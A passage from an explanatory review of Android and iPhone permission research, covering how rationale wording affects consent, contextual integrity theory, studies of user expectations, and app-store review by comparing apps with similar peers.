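| A reminder that the user can change the permission later | × 1.28 | Not significant |
| A mention of the privacy policy on the developer's website | × 1.07, not significant | +0.11 |

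The guarantee raised consent most, although participants had no evidence that it was true. With the study's plainest message, which only warned that the app could not work correctly without the permission, the odds of allowing it were 1.76, or a probability of about 64%. Adding the guarantee would raise this to about 72%. Mentioning a privacy policy also made people feel better informed, even though it gave no information about the request.

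Stating a specific purpose, the part of an explanation most useful to a checker, had no significant effect on whether people allowed the request, though the effect may have been too small for the study to detect. Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel note a similar result in an earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues on iPhone rationales, where explanations raised consent whether or not they were meaningful. If specificity does not affect consent, developers gain little from being specific.

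Participants in the 2025 experiment judged pictures of imaginary requests, so the size of these effects on real phones is uncertain. But the messages were randomly assigned, so the wording probably caused the differences.

### Evidence from people's own phones

Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, observed real permission decisions by 1,719 people in ten countries and regions. Participants kept a monitoring app on their own Android phones for 30 days. The app recorded about 36,000 decisions and followed some with a short survey.

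Participants refused 16.7% of requests overall. They refused 12.2% of the requests they said they had expected and 26.9% of those they had not. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for country, age, type of permission and other factors. However, the survey came just after the decision, so some people may have called a request unexpected because they had refused it.

Cao and colleagues also asked participants, when they installed an app, which permissions they thought it would need. Participants gave these answers before making any decision, and the gap was smaller. They refused 10.2% of the requests they had predicted and 14.2% of those they had not. The smaller gap may also reflect how little people know about an app before they use it. In a quarter of the cases where the study recorded both answers, the participant had not predicted the request at installation but expected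 it by the time it appeared.

Only 15% of the apps explained any of their requests. Participants refused 7.1% of requests with an explanation and 15.4% of those without one. The study did not measure the quality of the explanations, so the comparison does not separate good explanations from vague or false ones.

The 7.1% also leaves out some refusals. Many apps show their rationale in a dialog with a button such as "Not now". If the user taps it, the app may never make the formal request, and the main figures do not include the refusal. Cao and colleagues found 540 such cases among the English messages, but did not adjust their refusal rates because the practice affected few apps.

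However, the omission could greatly affect the comparison between explained and unexplained requests. The study recorded 1,804 explanations that led to a formal decision, and a 7.1% refusal rate would make about 128 of these refusals. Counting the other 540 as refusals gives 668 in 2,344 cases, or about 28%. This is rough, since some users may have tapped "Not now" and accepted later. Still, the lower refusal rate in Cao and colleagues' data is weak evidence that explanations persuade people. The experiments are better evidence because they recorded a decision whether or not the request included an explanation.

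### Rationales on websites

Websites also give rationales when they ask the browser for access to a camera, microphone or location, or for permission to send notifications. For *Permission Rationales in the Web Ecosystem*, Elbitar, Khodayari and colleagues (2025) started from 770,000 pages on which Chrome users had seen such requests. They used language models to find likely rationales, then checked them by hand.

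The software flagged 7,254 different texts, but reviewers confirmed only 3,674 as rationales. Many of the others looked like rationales when read out of context but came from tutorials or user comments. An automated checker would therefore need to use a sentence's position on the page as well as its wording.

The team found about 85,000 pages with a rationale. Nearly 83,000 of these used one of ten ready-made libraries, most of which handle notifications. One library, OneSignal, accounted for about 64,000 pages, nearly all with the message "We'd like to show you notifications for the latest news and updates". That is the library's standard wording, so it gives a checker almost no information about the website itself.

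The researchers then compared the messages with Chrome's records of how users responded. These are some of the differences in grant rates, after accounting for the type of permission and the other features they had coded:

| Feature of the message | Difference in grant rate |
|---|---|
| A direct request for permission | +30 percentage points |
| A reassurance about the use of data | +11 points |
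| An explanation of what the permission is for | +4 points |
| An overlay covering the page before or during the browser's request | +41 points |

The overlays often dimmed the page and used an arrow to point to the browser's request. They had the strongest association with consent, but an overlay gives no reason for the request.

None of these figures shows that a message caused people to agree. Websites that use different messages also differ in their purpose and reputation, and the records of users' decisions date from about a year and a half after the team collected the pages. As with "Not now" buttons, users who turn down the website's own message may never see the browser's request, which raises the recorded grant rate even if the message persuades nobody.

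### Testing a stated reason against behaviour

A developer's rationale for a permission request is a claim, and users' acceptance of it is no evidence that it is true. A store that treated every explained request as justified would reward the developers who wrote the most reassuring messages. It would also accept guarantees about personal data from developers who broke them.

Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel warn that malicious developers could exploit the wording that worked best in their study. They suggest that app reviewers check an app's behaviour against the developer's rationales, though how much this helps depends on what each rationale claims.

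| Stated reason | What a checker could test |
|---|---|
| The app needs the permission "to work correctly" | Almost nothing, because nearly any use would fit |
| The radio pauses when a call comes in | Whether the app also requests permission to make calls, and what else its code does with phone data |
| The developer transfers no personal data outside the phone | Whether the app sends any such data, since one transfer disproves the claim |
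| The app uses location to award points for visiting shops | Whether the feature exists and where the app sends the location, but not what the company does with it later |

CheckPoints, a shopping rewards app owned by the data broker InMarket, asked iPhone users for their location with the explanation "This allows us to award you extra points for walking into stores", as NYU's *How "Location, Location, Location" Can Lead to "Enforcement, Enforcement, Enforcement"* records. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), InMarket also compared people's location histories with places of interest to advertisers, then sorted people into nearly 2,000 audience lists, such as "parents of preschoolers".

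The FTC used InMarket's stated reasons for requesting location as part of the evidence in its case against the company. Mondaq's *FTC poised to ban data broker* reports the FTC's claim that InMarket had led users to believe its apps would use location only to award points or send shopping-list reminders. The explanation in the iPhone request did not contain the word "only", but the FTC still treated the incomplete reason as deceptive. It could hardly have done so as directly if the app had asked for location just "to work correctly".

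A specific reason is worth recording even if nobody can verify it immediately, because reviewers can compare it with later versions of the app and regulators can compare it with what the company does with the data. But the prospect of these checks also gives developers a motive to stay vague, especially if stating a specific purpose does little to persuade users to grant permission. Stores that want specific reasons will probably have to require them, as Apple does in its review of iPhone apps.

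Shen and colleagues argue that the operating system should supply more of the information itself, because developers may have reasons to omit some of it. Of the five kinds of information they tested, users found it most helpful to know whether an app could use a permission in the background. An operating system can provide that fact without relying on the developer, but it cannot determine in the same way why the developer wants the data.

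## Contextual integrity and the permissions users expect

A permission system cannot distinguish between InMarket's two uses of location, awarding shopping points and building audiences for advertisers, because both begin with an app reading the phone's location.

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that distinguishes between such uses. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain why people object to surveillance in public places, even though what they do there is not secret. She argued that every social setting has norms about information, and that a practice violates privacy when it breaks those norms.

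### The five parameters

The 2004 version of contextual integrity had two kinds of norms. Norms of appropriateness govern what people may reveal in a setting, and norms of distribution govern where the information may go next. For example, Zimmer (2005) writes in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* that it is appropriate for patients to tell a doctor about their physical condition but not their salary.

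*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) sets out a fuller version of contextual integrity, in which a norm describes an information flow by five parameters: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the conditions under which the information moves). *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum, 2015) illustrates them with a mortgage application. The applicant is the subject, a credit bureau is the sender, the bank is the recipient, and the type of information is a credit report. The transmission principle is that the applicant has signed a waiver.

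Consent is only one of the principles that can govern how information moves. Information may also be shared in confidence, disclosed because a law requires it, or sold. Nissenbaum therefore rejects the views that privacy is control over one's information and that it is secrecy. A bank that receives a credit report under the usual conditions does not reduce the applicant's privacy.

Suppose a driver asks a navigation app for a route. The app reads the phone's location and sends it to a map service, then sends the same reading to an advertising company.

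| Parameter | Flow to the map service | Flow to the advertiser |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The driver | The driver |
| Sender | The navigation app | The navigation app |
| Recipient | The map service | An advertising company |
| Type of information | Current location | Current location |
| Transmission principle | Used to work out the route the driver asked for | Sold, to choose advertisements |

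The first flow fits the norms of asking for directions, because giving directions requires knowing where the traveller is. The second has a different recipient and different terms, and does not help the driver navigate. Android's location permission specifies only the app and the type of data, which are the same in both columns. The app would also pass the earlier checks, since its code uses the permission and its description explains it.

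Contextual integrity is also hard to apply to location data. Nissenbaum (2019) points out that GPS coordinates have no meaning in any social setting until someone works out what is at that spot. Norms about medical information apply to "this person visited a clinic", but it is unclear which norms apply to the coordinates from which a company could infer the visit.

### The formal model

In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006), Barth, Datta and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, turned part of the theory into logic that a computer can check. Their model contains a set of agents, such as people and companies, and a set of attributes, such as location. The state of knowledge *k* is a set of triples (p, q, t), each meaning that agent p knows attribute t of agent q.

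Kafura (2009), in *Contextual Integrity*, a set of lecture slides, gives the basic step of the model. When an agent sends a message m to recipient r, the recipient learns what the message contains:

new k = old k ∪ {(r, q, t) for every pair (q, t) in m}

Agents also have roles, such as doctor or patient, and each context is a group of roles. Norms refer to these roles and come in two forms:

- Positive norm: the sender, recipient and subject have certain roles, the attribute is of a certain type, **and** condition C holds.
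- Negative norm: **if** the roles and the attribute match, **then** condition C must hold.

A message complies if, for each piece of information in it, at least one positive norm allows the flow and no negative norm is broken:

allowed = (positive₁ or positive₂ or …) and (negative₁ and negative₂ and …)

The condition C expresses the transmission principle. Barth and colleagues write it in temporal logic, which can express that something happened earlier or must happen later. For the navigation app, a positive norm might allow location to flow from the app to a map service if the driver has asked for a route. A negative norm might require anyone who receives a location to delete it later. The flow to the map service then complies as long as the service later deletes the location. The flow to the advertiser is a violation as soon as it occurs, because no positive norm allows it.

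The contextual integrity model can express many of the privacy rules in US laws on health records, children's data and financial data. Standard procedures can then determine whether a set of norms is consistent and whether an action complies with it. But a phone's operating system cannot check whether a map company deletes a location, and people still have to decide what the norms are. Researchers have since tried contextual rules on AI assistants.

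### What apps do when nobody is looking

Researchers who study phones have mostly approached that second problem by asking users. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues lent modified Samsung phones to 36 people, who used them as their main phones for a week. The phones took occasional screenshots and logged each time an app used a permission, along with what was on the screen and whether the user could tell the app was running.

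In that week, the phones logged 27 million requests, or more than 100,000 per person per day. Many were routine checks of the network connection. About 75% came when the user had no sign that the app was running, including 60% when the screen was off. Android displayed its GPS icon for only 0.04% of the requests for location data because apps usually got location from other sources, such as nearby cell towers and Wi-Fi networks.

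At the end of the week, participants saw screenshots taken when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions. In one, the user was playing Solitaire while Spotify scanned for Wi-Fi networks in the background. The researchers told participants what the app had accessed and asked whether they would have prevented it.

Participants would have blocked 149 of 423 such requests (35%), and 30 of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one. They would have blocked about half of the 149 because the access had nothing to do with the app's purpose. One participant wrote, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am". They would have blocked about a third because the data was too private, whether or not the app needed it.

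Participants would have blocked 29% of requests from apps they could see and 43% of those from apps they could not. A visible app gives its user a clue to why it requests the data, though often a weak one. When participants had to pick from a list what an app had just accessed, they were right 44% of the time for visible apps and 29% for invisible ones. Wijesekera and colleagues acknowledge that some of the objections may therefore have come from not knowing how an app worked.

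The survey also left out two of the five parameters. Participants learned which app had read which data, but not who received the data afterwards or on what terms. Someone who approved of a weather app reading their location probably assumed it was used for the forecast.

### Predicting what a user would allow

Asking users about every access is impractical, because apps on these phones requested sensitive permissions about every 20 seconds. Android 6.0 asks the first time an app requests a permission and applies the answer to later requests, even in quite different circumstances. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) measured how often this approach leads to the wrong decision and trained a classifier to make fewer mistakes.

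The data came from 131 people who used a modified version of Android for an average of 32 days in early 2016. About once a day, the phone displayed a prompt asking whether the participant would have allowed a recent use of a sensitive permission. The answers did not affect the app. Participants answered 4,224 prompts and said they would have denied 60% of the requests.

The classifier used three groups of features:

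- the circumstances of the request: the permission, the time of day, and whether the app was visible
- the user's habits, such as how often they made calls, visited secure websites or let the screen lock itself
- the user's past decisions: how often they had denied the same permission to the same app, or while the same app was on the screen, at the same level of visibility

The table gives the accuracy for the median participant. The researchers called the 53% of participants who allowed at least 90% of requests, or denied at least 90%, "Defaulters" and the rest "Contextuals".

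| Method | Contextuals | Defaulters | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask at first use | 64.5% | 93.3% | 84.6% |
| Circumstances and the user's identity | 69.3% | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Circumstances and habits | 69.5% | 95.9% | 83.9% |
| Circumstances and past decisions | 75.5% | 99.2% | 92.2% |

The best version cut the error rate from 15.4% to 7.8%, but it asked each user about 24 questions, compared with 12 for asking at first use. To ask fewer questions, the team then started with a model trained on the other 130 participants' answers and added the new user's answer the first time each combination of app, permission and visibility came up. After 12 questions, the error rate was 3.2%.

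That figure depends heavily on the Defaulters, whose answers are easy to predict. For the median Contextual user, asking at first use was wrong 35.5% of the time. The new method cut this error rate by 43%, to about 20%. So the classifier did worst with the people whose decisions depended on context, the same people a contextual permission system is meant to serve.

Wijesekera and colleagues aimed to detect when circumstances had changed enough that a user might decide differently. They did not claim to capture everything Nissenbaum means by context. In the navigation example, their system could detect the app reading location in the background, but it would not detect an advertiser receiving a reading taken during the drive.

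### Reading the purpose from the screen

The contents of an app's screen give more evidence of purpose than the app's visibility alone. *Keeping Context In Mind* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) describes COSMOS, a system that checks whether what the user sees explains the access. It considers what triggered the request (for example, which button), when the request came (after a tap, or as soon as the app opened), and the surrounding context, which it infers from the text and layout of the screen.

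To train their classifiers, the researchers traced sensitive function calls in each app's code back to the buttons and screens that trigger them, then ran the app to see how those screens looked. They labelled 6,560 requests from 1,844 apps, some popular and some malicious, according to whether the screen supported the request. The best classifier reached 95.8% precision and 95.5% recall.

Such a check can catch a walkie-talkie app that told users to "Press & Hold" to talk but began recording as soon as it opened, even though the app's description would have explained the microphone permission. COSMOS can also clear requests that a description check would flag. If a user taps "Invite" on a page for inviting friends, the app has a good reason to send a text message, even if its store description doesn't mention invitations.

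The high scores show that a program can reproduce the researchers' reading of a screen, but they need some discounting because the researchers labelled the requests by looking at the same screens, buttons and events that the classifier took its features from. When 24 people judged 50 location requests that had no obvious answer, the median F1 for predicting their decisions was lower, at 84.7%.

In a smaller experiment, Fu and colleagues showed participants screens with a location-based feature in the middle and an advertisement at the bottom. At first, 79% chose to grant access to their location, but about 74% of those participants changed their minds when they learned that the advertisement had made the request. The screen and the type of data stayed the same, so this is fairly direct evidence that people care about the difference between the two columns of the navigation example. COSMOS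 can detect that difference when an advertisement makes its own request. But if the map requests the location and the company later sells it, COSMOS allows the request because it fits what is on the screen.

### A larger study of expectations

For *Effect of User Expectation on Mobile App Privacy*, presented in 2022, Mendes, Brandão and colleagues lent phones running Android 9 to 93 people in Portugal for at least a week. Whenever an app checked for a sensitive permission, even from the background, the phone prompted the participant to allow or deny it, unless they had answered the same prompt in the past half hour. Each prompt also included the question, "For what you were doing with the phone, is this request expected?"

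Participants answered 65,261 of these questions and had not expected 46% of the requests. They allowed 92% of the expected requests and 38% of the unexpected ones, a much wider gap than Cao and colleagues found on people's own phones. This may be partly because Cao and colleagues recorded only Android's usual prompts, while these participants also decided about access that Android would normally have granted without asking. In 15% of the decisions, Android would have allowed the request based on an earlier answer, but the participant denied it.

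Visibility affected participants' decisions less than it had in 2015. They allowed 68% of requests from visible apps and 62% of requests from background apps. Visibility did affect their expectations. They expected about 60% of requests from visible apps but only 34% of requests from background apps.

Users also sometimes allow requests they don't expect. Participants expected only 24% of requests for the call log but allowed 77% of them. Some participants allowed or denied nearly everything, regardless of what they expected. Most participants were young, and more than half worked or studied in computing, so the exact percentages may not hold for other users.

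Android has since adopted some of these ideas. Android 10 introduced a separate permission for reading location in the background. Android 11 lets users grant a permission for one-time use, and it withdraws permissions from apps that have gone unused for months.

### When people come to expect bad practice

These studies measured what people expect or would allow. Wijesekera and colleagues took contextual integrity to be about this, and wrote in both papers that privacy violations occur when apps use data in ways that defy users' expectations. Nissenbaum (2019) instead requires that information flows conform to *legitimate* norms. Serge Egelman co-wrote both Wijesekera papers but uses Nissenbaum's definition in *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity*, which describes a later project. He adds that protecting privacy does not mean letting information flow only when the person it is about allows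 it.

The difference matters because people come to expect what is commonly done. If every free navigation app sold its users' locations for ten years, most drivers might come to expect it. Surveys would then find that the sales didn't surprise them, and a classifier trained on their answers would let the sales continue. Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Verifiable Contextual Integrity Norms*, proposed collecting the majority's privacy norms and encoding them in logic that a program can enforce. That would supply the rules the formal model lacks, but would also enforce a bad practice once most people had accepted it.

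In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis objects to the theory itself because a company can change its practices so gradually that no single step looks like a breach, and once the norm has moved, it becomes the new standard under the theory. Diamantis adds that court errors would accumulate in one direction, because a company can return with a slightly different version of a practice that a judge wrongly forbids, while a wrongly allowed practice spreads and people get used to it. Nissenbaum had already conceded in her 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*, that the framework seems to offer "no buffer against insidious shifts in practice", in a passage that Diamantis quotes.

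Nissenbaum (2015) accepts that not every expectation deserves to be met, so she treats existing norms only as a starting point. She proposes judging information flows in three layers: who benefits and who is harmed or put at risk, moral and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and the purposes of the setting itself. For example, if lax access to medical records makes patients avoid treatment, it defeats the purpose of health care, even if everyone is used to it. She also refuses to let a company's business model define the setting, since the company could then justify any flow that made money.

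The test gives a reason to reject the navigation app's sale of locations even if every driver expects it. The setting exists to help people get around, and the sale exposes them to risks without doing that. The company could reply that advertising pays for a free map, which also helps people get around. Diamantis argues that the theory cannot settle such disputes, because it does not rank the values it lists and the parties can disagree about what the setting is. Nissenbaum has compared using Google's search engine to doing research in a library, which suggests that searches should be confidential. But Diamantis had to show a driver's licence to get his son a library card, so Google could use the same comparison to justify demanding identification.

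Nissenbaum's answer meets the charge that the theory must approve whatever people have come to expect, but it is less convincing about who would challenge a practice that no longer surprises anyone. The phone studies did not apply her answer, since their classifiers learned from users' answers or researchers' labels and took no account of a setting's purposes. This is typical of research on how people use technology. *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* (Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak, 2024) found that such work mostly identifies which flows people consider appropriate and rarely uses the full theory to evaluate them. *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* (Tschantz and Nissenbaum, 2023) reports progress on deriving legitimate norms from a context's purpose, but says that more work is needed on how those purposes are determined.

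An app store could still investigate requests that surprise users, but a lack of surprise is a poor reason to approve a request, especially when the practice has become common. To decide whether navigation apps may sell location data, the store would need its own rule, justified by something other than what users have learned to tolerate.

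## App-store review and comparison with similar apps

An app store can base its own standard for judging access on what similar apps use. If hardly any colouring-book apps request the phone's precise location, one that does needs an explanation, while a navigation app requesting it does not. The standard comes from the apps already in the store, so nobody has to survey users or write down what each kind of app may do.

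### How CHABADA finds unusual apps

Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues (2014), in *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions*, turned this idea into a program called CHABADA. They pointed out that an action can be suspicious in one app and normal in another. WhatsApp sends the user's contacts to a server when it first runs, and some games take payment through text messages to premium numbers. CHABADA therefore looks for actions that are unusual among apps with similar descriptions:

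1. **Collection.** In early 2013, the team repeatedly downloaded the 150 most popular free apps in each of Google Play's 30 categories. They dropped apps with very short descriptions and apps that called no sensitive functions, which left 22,521.
2. **Topics.** A statistical method called latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) finds words that tend to occur in the same descriptions, such as "map", "traffic" and "route". The team had it find 30 such topics. For London Restaurants, a guide to places to eat, it gave a probability of 59.8% for navigation and travel, 19.9% for food and recipes, and 14.0% for a second travel topic.
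3. **Clusters.** A second algorithm, K-means, groups apps with similar topic probabilities. The team tried different numbers of groups and kept the division that separated the apps best, which had 32 clusters.
4. **Sensitive calls.** For each app, CHABADA lists the functions in the code that require a permission, using the map that Felt and colleagues had built for Stowaway. It counts a function only if the app's manifest also requests the permission.
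5. **Outliers.** Within each cluster, a one-class support vector machine learns which functions the apps usually call. This kind of model trains only on examples assumed to be normal, so it needs no known malware. CHABADA then ranks the apps by how far they depart from the usual pattern.

London Restaurants was in the navigation and travel cluster, where apps normally read the phone's location and use the internet. It was an outlier because it also read the phone number, the device's identifier and the list of the user's accounts. The app sent this information to an advertising service that its description did not mention.

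AutoCog also learns from other apps, but it looks for phrases in an app's description that explain a permission. CHABADA doesn't flag access that the description leaves unexplained, as long as apps with similar descriptions use it too.

### What CHABADA found

Gorla and colleagues examined the five most unusual apps in each cluster, 160 in all. One of the researchers read each app's description and code, and judged 42 apps (26%) malicious, 20 (13%) dubious and 98 (61%) benign. Many of the "malicious" apps contained advertising libraries that collected phone numbers, locations or email accounts without the description mentioning it. The dubious ones included an UNO game that read the user's location for no stated reason.

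The team also tested CHABADA on 172 known malicious apps, mixed with ordinary apps that were not in its training data. To find out whether the clusters helped, they repeated the test with Google Play's categories and with no groups.

| How the program grouped the apps | Malicious apps flagged | Ordinary apps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CHABADA's 32 clusters | 56% | 16% |
| Google Play's 30 categories | 47% | 16% |
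| No groups | 24% | 15% |

The choice of similar apps to compare against matters a great deal. Ordinary apps far outnumbered malicious ones, and CHABADA flagged on average about 97 malicious apps and 354 ordinary ones, so only about one in five flagged apps was malicious.

Kuznetsov, Gorla and colleagues (2014), in *Mining Android Apps for Anomalies*, later raised the detection rate to 74% and cut false alarms to 11%. They gave more weight to rarely used functions, tuned the model, and removed outliers from the training data so that the model learned normal behaviour from more typical apps. The paper places the removed apps in a "grey area", suspicious but not classified as malicious. Some clusters had so many outliers that they showed no clear pattern of normal behaviour.

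### Peer groups at Google

Topics are sometimes a poor guide to what software does. In *Apples and Oranges*, Jana, Erlingsson and Ion (2015) applied LDA to the descriptions of 44,000 Chrome extensions. One topic consisted of words like "page", "click", "search" and "link", and its extensions ranged from web development tools to entertainment. Such a mixed group can still help to detect malware if the malicious apps differ from everything else in it. Detecting over-requests requires peers that do the same job, because apps that do different jobs can't be expected to need the same access.

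Jana and colleagues instead formed groups from the developers' chosen categories and the store's lists of related items. They assumed that developers were careless, not malicious, and wanted a score that a developer could understand:

score = number of sensitive permissions that the app has but fewer than 5% of its peers have

The limit was 5% for Android apps and 10% for Chrome extensions. Eight extensions for managing browser tabs scored between 0 and 4, so some developers evidently managed with less access than others. Two of the three researchers worked at Google, and both the Chrome and Android stores had already begun using the technique.

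Google described its own system for Android in *Identifying Intrusive Mobile Apps Using Peer Group Analysis* (Pelikan, Hogben and Erlingsson, 2017). The system compared each app's permissions and observed behaviour with those of similar apps. The results helped staff decide which apps to promote and which to examine more closely.

*Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google chose the peer apps. Store categories were too broad, since "Travel and Local" contained both navigation apps and hotel booking apps. Records of which apps users clicked on in succession were more useful, but they could pair a game with a discussion forum about it and did not exist for new apps.

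To combine the two kinds of evidence, the team translated each app's description, title and category into English where necessary, and added the ten apps most closely related to it in the click records. A language model called word2vec then assigned every app 200 numbers, so that apps with similar words and clicks got similar numbers. The difference between two apps' numbers gives the distance between them. The closest email app was 0.41 from Gmail, while a messaging app was 0.68 away and a chess app 0.85. An app's peers were its nearest neighbours, usually between 190 and 200 apps.

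Seventeen Google employees rated the similarity of pairs of apps without knowing which method had chosen them. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings averaged 0.81 for pairs chosen by the new method and 0.51 for pairs chosen by LDA.

### Warnings to developers

In August 2017, Google began warning developers when their app requested a permission that fewer than 1% of similar apps requested. It raised the threshold to 3% in September 2018. The warning appeared in a private report of automated test results, which developers could read before releasing an app. Google told them that users preferred apps with fewer permissions and that unnecessary permissions could affect the app's visibility in the store, but developers could ignore the warning.

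By February 2019, Google had warned the developers of 19,215 apps about 28,446 permissions. Of these apps, 11,289 (59%) later dropped at least one permission. Peddinti and colleagues compared the warned apps with two other groups.

| Group | Number of apps | Share that dropped a permission | Permissions dropped per app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual request, with a warning | 19,215 | 59% | 2.7 |
| Unusual request, no warning | About 12,000 | 45% | 1.7 |
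| No unusual request | More than 1 million | 9% | 0.3 |

The second group is the best guide to what would have happened without warnings, and comparison with it suggests that the warnings raised the share by about 14 percentage points. Even this estimate is uncertain, because Google did not assign the warnings at random. The developers in the second group did not receive the test reports and may have differed in other ways too.

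The 59% also includes apps whose developers dropped only permissions that the warning had not mentioned. Developers dropped 5,725 (20%) of the permissions that Google had warned them about, so at most 5,725 apps, or 30% of those that received warnings, dropped a permission named in the warning. Peddinti and colleagues suggest that a warning about one permission prompted developers to reconsider the others. This is plausible, but many of the other removals would probably have happened anyway.

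Developers dropped the permission to list the user's accounts after 65% of warnings, but dropped the camera permission after only 7%. Some who kept the camera permission may have had good reasons. In *Helping Developers with Permission Requests*, a later post about the warnings, Peddinti, Taft and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that an app may have a feature that similar apps lack, and they leave the final decision to the developer.

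### Where peer comparison goes wrong

Peer comparison cannot detect an unnecessary permission request that many similar apps also make. Of the flashlight apps that Avast examined, 19% asked to read contacts and 8% to record audio. If those apps formed one peer group, both percentages would be well above Google's 3% limit, and neither request would trigger a warning.

Peddinti and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss an unnecessary permission if more than 97% of an app's peers requested it. But under their own rule, the warnings stop at a much lower share. If an app has 200 peers, it gets no warning once six of them request the same unnecessary permission.

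In CHABADA's "money" cluster, intrusive advertising libraries were so common that the program flagged two poker games for not collecting sensitive information. Gorla and colleagues conclude that CHABADA can detect only whether an app's behaviour is common, not whether it is good.

Comparison with similar apps can also wrongly flag new kinds of app. CHABADA flagged the music service SoundCloud mainly because it recorded audio, which few apps in its cluster did, although its description explained that users could record and share their own music. It also flagged Llama, an app that switched the ringtone according to the user's location and calendar. Checking the description for an explanation, as WHYPER does, could clear apps like these. Jana and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary for this reason.

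A developer can also influence the comparison by how they word the description. Gorla and colleagues note that if the description of London Restaurants had disclosed its advertising, the app would have fallen into an "advertisements" cluster and no longer been an outlier. The disclosure would have helped users, but a restaurant guide still would not have needed their phone numbers.

Some apps were put in the wrong cluster by accident. A keyboard app was grouped with language-learning apps because more than half of its description was about the languages it supported, and a hamster game was grouped with religious wallpapers. A developer who wanted an app to be compared with apps that request more access could try to get it misgrouped deliberately.

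Google's method is harder to manipulate because it also uses clicks. But a new app has no clicks, so at its first review Google can pick its peers only from the developer's words. Peddinti and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to manipulate a private warning. That argument is weaker if Google also uses peer groups to decide which apps to promote or investigate, as Pelikan and colleagues described.

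### What Google and Apple require

A written rule can forbid a practice no matter how common it is among apps. As of 2026, Google's *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information* allows developers to request sensitive access only for current features promoted in the app's store listing. Description-to-permission fidelity is therefore a condition of being in the store. The policy also bans the sale of personal data obtained through permissions, so a navigation app may not sell its users' locations even if all its competitors do.

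Google has stricter rules for some kinds of access:

| Access | Main requirements on Google Play |
|---|---|
| Text messages and call logs | The app must be the user's default app for messages or calls, or the default assistant, with limited exceptions |
| Location | The developer may not request it solely for advertising or analytics, and must choose approximate or foreground access if that is enough |
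| All photos and videos | The developer must explain why Android's photo picker, which shares only the pictures a user selects, is not enough |
| All files | The app must need this access for a critical function and pass a review before release |

An app's access to text messages and call logs must serve its main purpose, which Google defines as features without which the app would be "broken" or unusable. The yoga app that offered to share exercises by SMS passed WHYPER's check with one sentence in its listing, but it would fail this test because people can do yoga without sending texts.

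Developers must also justify some permission requests directly to Google. Google's *Declare permissions for your app* explains that a form appears during the release process if an app requests certain high-risk permissions, and that Google may have to approve the request. Google began enforcing this for text messages and call logs in January 2019, when Bankhead's *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes* (2019) announced that the company would remove apps whose developers had not submitted the form.

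Apple puts more weight on the reasons that users see. iPhone app developers must write a *purpose string*, the explanation that appears when an app asks for access. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require these strings to "clearly and completely describe your use of the data". In a talk for developers, Apple shows strings that would fail review and rewrites them to be more specific. Developers therefore can't rely on vague reasons, even though these work about as well on users as specific ones.

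Apple's guidelines also include a data-minimization rule, under which apps should request only data relevant to their core functionality and, where possible, use a picker instead of requesting all of a user's photos or contacts. Developers may not reuse data for a new purpose without further consent, unless the law allows it. They may share data with third parties for advertising if they disclose this and get permission, so the rules permit more uses of data than a strict reading of "core functionality" would suggest.

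To help reviewers compare an app with its description, Apple bans hidden features and requires developers to describe new features specifically in notes to the review team. Developers must also provide a demo account or demo mode if the app requires a login. Apple may change an app's store category if the developer's choice is far off.

Even so, a reviewer sees only part of what happens to the data. InMarket's purpose string would not meet Apple's current requirement that purpose strings be complete, because it left out the advertising audiences, but a reviewer could not have found the omission by using the app.

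### How well the stores check

Both companies publish large enforcement figures. Google reports that in 2025 it stopped more than 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data. It runs over 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes, and its human reviewers now use generative AI to find complex malicious patterns faster.

Google reported a corresponding figure of 1.3 million apps for 2024. The news site heise online, in *Google*, interpreted the drop as a sign that more developers were following the rules. The number may also have fallen because Google detected a smaller share of violations or changed how it counted them.

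Apple (2026) reports that in 2025 it rejected over 443,000 submissions for privacy violations and over 22,000 for hidden or undocumented features. The first figure covers violations of all Apple's privacy rules, including those on missing privacy policies, and not just requests for more access than an app needs. It also counts submissions rather than apps, and Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* notes that developers may submit the same app several times before Apple approves it.

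These figures can't be used to calculate recall or precision, because they omit how many over-requests the stores missed and how often the stores were wrong to object. To estimate both, independent reviewers would have to examine random samples of a store's accepted and rejected apps.

App-store reviewers sometimes miss serious cases, though the following examples don't show how often. The 42 apps that Gorla and colleagues judged malicious had all been among the most popular free apps in their Google Play categories, though many had disappeared from the store by the time the paper was published. Heise online reports that in August 2025 researchers found 77 apps on Google Play that contained banking trojans and had been installed 19 million times in total.

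### What a store can do that researchers cannot

Outside researchers have to work with incomplete data. Gorla and colleagues had more than 1,200 malicious apps without descriptions, and could find suitable English descriptions for only 172, mostly by looking up the legitimate apps that the malware imitated. A store, by contrast, has the description of every app it has ever accepted, along with earlier versions, users' clicks and the developer's other apps.

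An app store can require a developer to explain a permission and refuse to publish the app until the developer answers, while a researcher has to guess the reason from the app's description and code. The store can also keep checking an app after approval, which matters because developers can still change it. In 2025, Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps whose developers had altered them to commit financial fraud after they passed review as ordinary games or utilities.

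Stores can also reward developers for requesting fewer permissions. Jana and colleagues suggest ranking apps with fewer unusual permissions higher in search results, and warning or banning developers who repeatedly request too much. Some developers respond to a warning alone. After Google warned them about one app, 3,758 developers also removed permissions from other apps they had not been warned about.

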